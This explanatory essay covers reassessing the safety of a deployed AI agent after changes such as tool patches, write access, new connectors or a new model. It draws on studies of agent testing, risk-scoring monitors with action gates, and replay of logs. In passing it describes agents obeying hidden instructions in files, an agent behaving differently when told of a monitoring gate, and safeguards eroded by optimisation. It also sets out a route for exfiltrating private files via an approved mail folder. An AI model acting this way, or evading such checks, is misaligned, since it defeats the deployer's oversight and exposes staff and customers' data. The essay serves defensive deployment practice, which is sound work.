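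The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single comparison of the old and new versions shows little. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. Detecting a ten-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 runs of each scenario, if the deployer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. Testing 50 scenarios would take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, so the cost depends heavily on the agent.

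Stopping each test as soon as the evidence was sufficient reduced the number of runs by 78%. Comparing the pattern of an agent's steps and tool calls detected 86% of behavioural changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. A different pattern is not always worse, so someone still has to examine it.

Smaller effects need many more runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates about 9 runs of a whole benchmark per agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect one point. Rare harms are harder still. If an agent completes n runs without harm, the deployer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below one in 1,000 only when

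0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995.

Even thousands of test runs are of little use if no test exercises what has changed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 small deliberate changes to ten systems of cooperating agents and checked whether three ordinary test suites detected them. In an airline system, for instance, the agent that answers common questions must not change seat bookings, and one of the changes lifted that ban. The suites detected only 40%, 50% and 56% of the changes that could lead to a forbidden tool call. They detected between 19% and 28% of the changes that deleted a ban but left the tool unavailable. Such a deletion does no immediate harm, but the ban will be missing if somebody later makes the tool available.

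A fourth suite, which included a test for every ban, caught every change, partly because the researchers counted only changes that at least one of its tests could reveal. The explanation for the gap is still convincing. In ordinary tests, an agent does its usual job, which rarely involves attempting something that used to be forbidden. A deployer should therefore write a test for each assumption in the hazard analysis about what the agent cannot do. For the file-reading agent, one test would be to tell it to delete a file, and the test would pass only if the file store blocked the deletion.

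An agent can also pass its tests because one safeguard makes up for the loss of another. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave an agent four overlapping written rules against using other people's passwords and proposed deleting them one at a time. In one sequence, a check that looked for new harm accepted three deletions. The final agent misused passwords in 2.5% of runs, within the researchers' 5% limit. When a weaker model replaced the original in that agent, the rate rose to 57.5%.

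Larger tests sometimes made this worse. In another experiment, one safety rule made the agent fail some of its tasks, and a system kept any edit that produced a statistically significant improvement. All six agents stayed protected with 20 tasks per test, but all six lost their protection with 40, because the larger test was better at detecting the benefit of dropping the rule. The two remedies So and colleagues found were to prevent routine updates from altering the safety rules and to test the agent with each remaining safeguard removed in turn.

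### Assessing a change from existing logs

A deployer that has logs of an agent can sometimes assess a change before running the changed agent. AGENT-RISK, a framework by Zhao and colleagues, shows how much the deployer can conclude from the logs and what further evidence it would need to answer the remaining questions. Their main case is an agent with a monitor, a second model that scores the risk of each proposed action. A gate uses the score to allow the action, end the run, or refuse the action and let the agent try again. The gate allowed every action in the logs, and the deployer is considering a stricter gate.

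For each logged run, or episode, a program works out what the new gate would have done at every step, up to the first step where it would have acted differently. There are three possible results:

- The episode agrees if the new gate would have allowed every step, so the logged outcome still holds.
- The episode is stopped if the new gate would have ended it. The log shows what happened before the stop, and the deployer declares in advance how to count the rest, for example as a failed task with no further harm.
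- The episode continues if the agent would have carried on after a refusal. The log does not show what it would have done next.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up episode of four steps, with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The new gate blocks anything above 0.94, so it first acts at the third step. If it ends the episode there, it prevents any harm at the fourth step but not at the second. If the log records only that the episode was harmful, a reviewer can't tell whether the gate would have prevented the harm. If the gate instead refuses the third action and lets the agent retry, the rest of the log no longer applies, because it was recorded under the old gate, which never refused anything.

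From a log of 300 episodes that recorded when harm occurred, Zhao and colleagues could show with 95% confidence that a gate which ends episodes would keep the harm rate below 6.4%. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could support was 15.9%. A deployer therefore has to decide what to log well before it knows which changes it will want to assess.

The method assumes that nothing changes except what the deployer has declared, so a supplier's silent update to the model or a tool would invalidate the result. It also assumes that the agent does not behave differently in anticipation of the change. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the share of episodes ended by the gate was 7 percentage points higher than when the gate was unannounced.

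The largest test used 7,200 logged episodes of an agent working in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where mistakes do no real damage. It covered two gates that refuse risky actions and allow retries. Approving a gate required 95% confidence that harm would occur in at most 25% of episodes and that the agent would succeed in at least 37%.

With the stricter gate, 4,271 episodes agreed with the log, and 387 of these were harmful. In another 92 the gate first acted at the last step, when the agent had no time to continue, and 23 of those had already involved harm. That left 2,837 episodes whose endings nobody could know. If all of them had ended in harm, the rate would have been

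(387 + 23 + 2,837) / 7,200 ≈ 45.1%.

If the agent had done no harm after a refusal, the rate would still have been 10.0%, because some of these episodes were already harmful before the gate acted. The 25% limit lies between the two rates, so the log alone could not show whether the actual rate was within the limit.

Zhao and colleagues had also saved the state of the sandbox before every step with a raised risk score. They restored each unresolved episode to the point of the first refusal and ran only the remainder. Of the 2,837 episodes, 730 turned out to be harmful, so the estimate became

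(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 ≈ 15.8%.

They then ran both gates live to check the estimates.

| | Milder gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate acted | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Harm rates consistent with the log | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate after the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate when run live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, from the reruns and live | Reject | Approve |

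The reruns gave the right decision for both gates. In all four such comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, live harm was higher than the estimate by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, so a deployer close to its limit should leave some margin.

The reruns needed about half as many model calls as the smallest live test that would reach the same decisions, but only because the log already existed. If a deployer had to create the log first, the live test would need about half as many calls as the log and reruns together.

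The logs were almost useless for assessing a new model. Given the same inputs, the original model reproduced all 99 episodes in that test and the proposed replacement reproduced none, so the deployer would have to rerun every episode from the beginning. Write access is also hard to assess from logs, because a read-only agent's logs contain no successful writes.

Replay is more useful for checking a repair to a tool. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replay a recorded incident with the repaired tool running live, while the earlier steps return their recorded answers. In six small incidents with simulated models, the test failed the faulty tool and passed the repaired one every time. But each recording covers only one input. When they deliberately altered the repaired tools in 192 ways, no test built from those recordings could have detected 110 of the alterations.

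### Four changes to the file-reading agent

Here is an invented hazard analysis for the file-reading agent, with the changes that would reopen each row.

| Row | What could go wrong | Why the review accepted it | Reopened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent alters or deletes a file | Its credential is read-only | Write access |
| 2 | The agent sends private text outside the company | None of its tools can reach outside | Tool patch, mail connector |
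| 3 | The agent obeys instructions hidden in a file | The worst result is a wrong answer, because of rows 1 and 2 | Tool patch, write access, mail connector |
| 4 | The agent shows an employee a file meant for someone else | In tests it always followed the access list | New model |
| 5 | The agent gives a wrong answer | It names its source, which the employee can open and check | Write access, new model |

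The tool patch lets the file reader open web addresses as well as files. Ameur and colleagues found a real patch that added a setting named "isUrl". The agent's credential is still read-only, but opening a web address sends that address to an outside server, and the agent could put private text in the address. The agent can also now read pages that anyone can write, so it is more likely to encounter hidden instructions.

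An ordinary update can give an agent write access. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced that new versions of these ChatGPT apps added actions, including writing where supported, and advised administrators to review the permissions. For the file-reading agent, write access clearly reopens row 1. It also reopens row 5, which is easier to overlook, because the employee's check is weaker if the agent can alter the source.

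When the deployer switches to a new model, the rows that depend on how the agent behaves need to be reviewed again. Rows 1 and 2 depend on the credential and the tools, so they hold whichever model the deployer uses. This is a good reason to prefer permissions to instructions as safeguards.

The mail connector makes the reasoning in row 2 false, but the deployer can restrict the connector. For example, the deployer could allow it to send only files from a folder called Approved, where staff put documents meant for customers.

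Two reviewers now assess write access and the mail connector separately, each using the original analysis. One accepts write access because nothing can leave the company and the file store keeps old versions, so staff can undo any damage. The other accepts the mail connector because only staff can put files in the Approved folder. Each is right about the change they reviewed, but with both changes in place the agent can copy a private file into Approved and mail it to anyone.

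Either reviewer would probably have caught this if their analysis had already included the other change, just as the second pump engineer needed the corrected pressure. For more protection, the deployer could have a person approve each message. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* recommends tying such an approval to a hash of the exact action, including its content and recipients, and checking just before the action that nothing has changed. If the agent swapped the attachment after approval, the program would refuse to send the message.

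In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often updates to different parts of an agent interact like this. They counted only pairs in which each update alone was safe and left the agent useful. Combining the two updates caused a safety failure in 22 of 157 pairs on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were dangerous only when all three were present, so checking every pair would have missed them.

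The rates range from 1.5% to 18% because the benchmarks differ in their tasks and in how the researchers formed the pairs. Even the lowest rate would be a concern for an agent that changes often, since twenty updates make 190 pairs, and at 1.5% about three of those would be dangerous.

### Is a new model ever a replacement in kind?

An agent is much easier to test than a chemical plant. After Flixborough, investigators had to build a full-size replica of the bypass to see how it failed. A deployer can copy an agent, put it in a dangerous situation in a sandbox 1,000 times and then delete the copies. It can also restore last week's version if the new one behaves badly, although this will not recall an email the new version has sent or undo a payment it has made.

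The copy has to start from realistic conditions. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a second agent took over a workspace from a first. The second agent caused harm in 11.5% of live runs, almost 12% of tests that started from a saved copy of that workspace, and 17.8% of tests that started from a clean one. The clean tests overestimated the rate of harm here, but in another setting they could just as easily underestimate it.

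In a plant, a new valve is a replacement in kind if it satisfies the design specification, but no list of properties would show that a new model will behave like the old one in a particular agent. A newer model in the same series can even do worse. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that the coding agent Live-SWE-agent solved 78.0% of a set of programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and 71.2% with the newer Opus 4.6. Another agent's score fell by only 1.2 percentage points after the same switch.

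A single behaviour can change more abruptly between model versions. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models keep the small tests that programmers write inside their code. Anthropic's Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them. Safety also depends on the combination of model and agent software. *AgentS4D* (2026) compared 20 combinations and found that no agent software had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour with all five models. A supplier's general safety results for a new model are therefore a poor substitute for testing it in the deployer's own agent.

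One reply is that tested behaviour can serve as the specification. The deployer writes tests for what the agent must do and must never do, and accepts any model that passes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a fixed set of tests runs whenever the model, instructions or main documents change. The tests check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a leak of sensitive data, and do not require identical wording.

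This argument is reasonable because a plant's specification can also be incomplete, as the pump's was. A good set of tests might describe the file-reading agent's job better than many old specifications describe a valve.

Engineers can infer less about untested cases when a model passes its tests than when a valve does. They understand steel well enough to expect a sound valve that holds 10 bar to hold 9 bar as well. A model that handles 500 test requests correctly might still mishandle the next one because the employee phrased it differently. *Masked Erosion* gives another reason for caution, since the weakened agent passed its tests until the researchers replaced the model.

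Comparing the old and new models can help find such cases. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of test requests for which the new version produces a different kind of outcome, such as refusing instead of answering. If the models differ on 12 of 400 requests (invented figures), the share is 3%, and somebody can read all 12 in an hour. The measure misses cases where both versions answer but only the new answer is wrong, so the deployer also needs to score the content.

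Test results therefore seem good enough to justify a shorter review of a new model, but not to exempt the model from review. For the file-reading agent, the deployer could leave rows 1 and 2 unchanged, repeat the tests for rows 4 and 5, and have someone read the requests on which the two models differ. That might take a day, which is far less work than a new hazard analysis.
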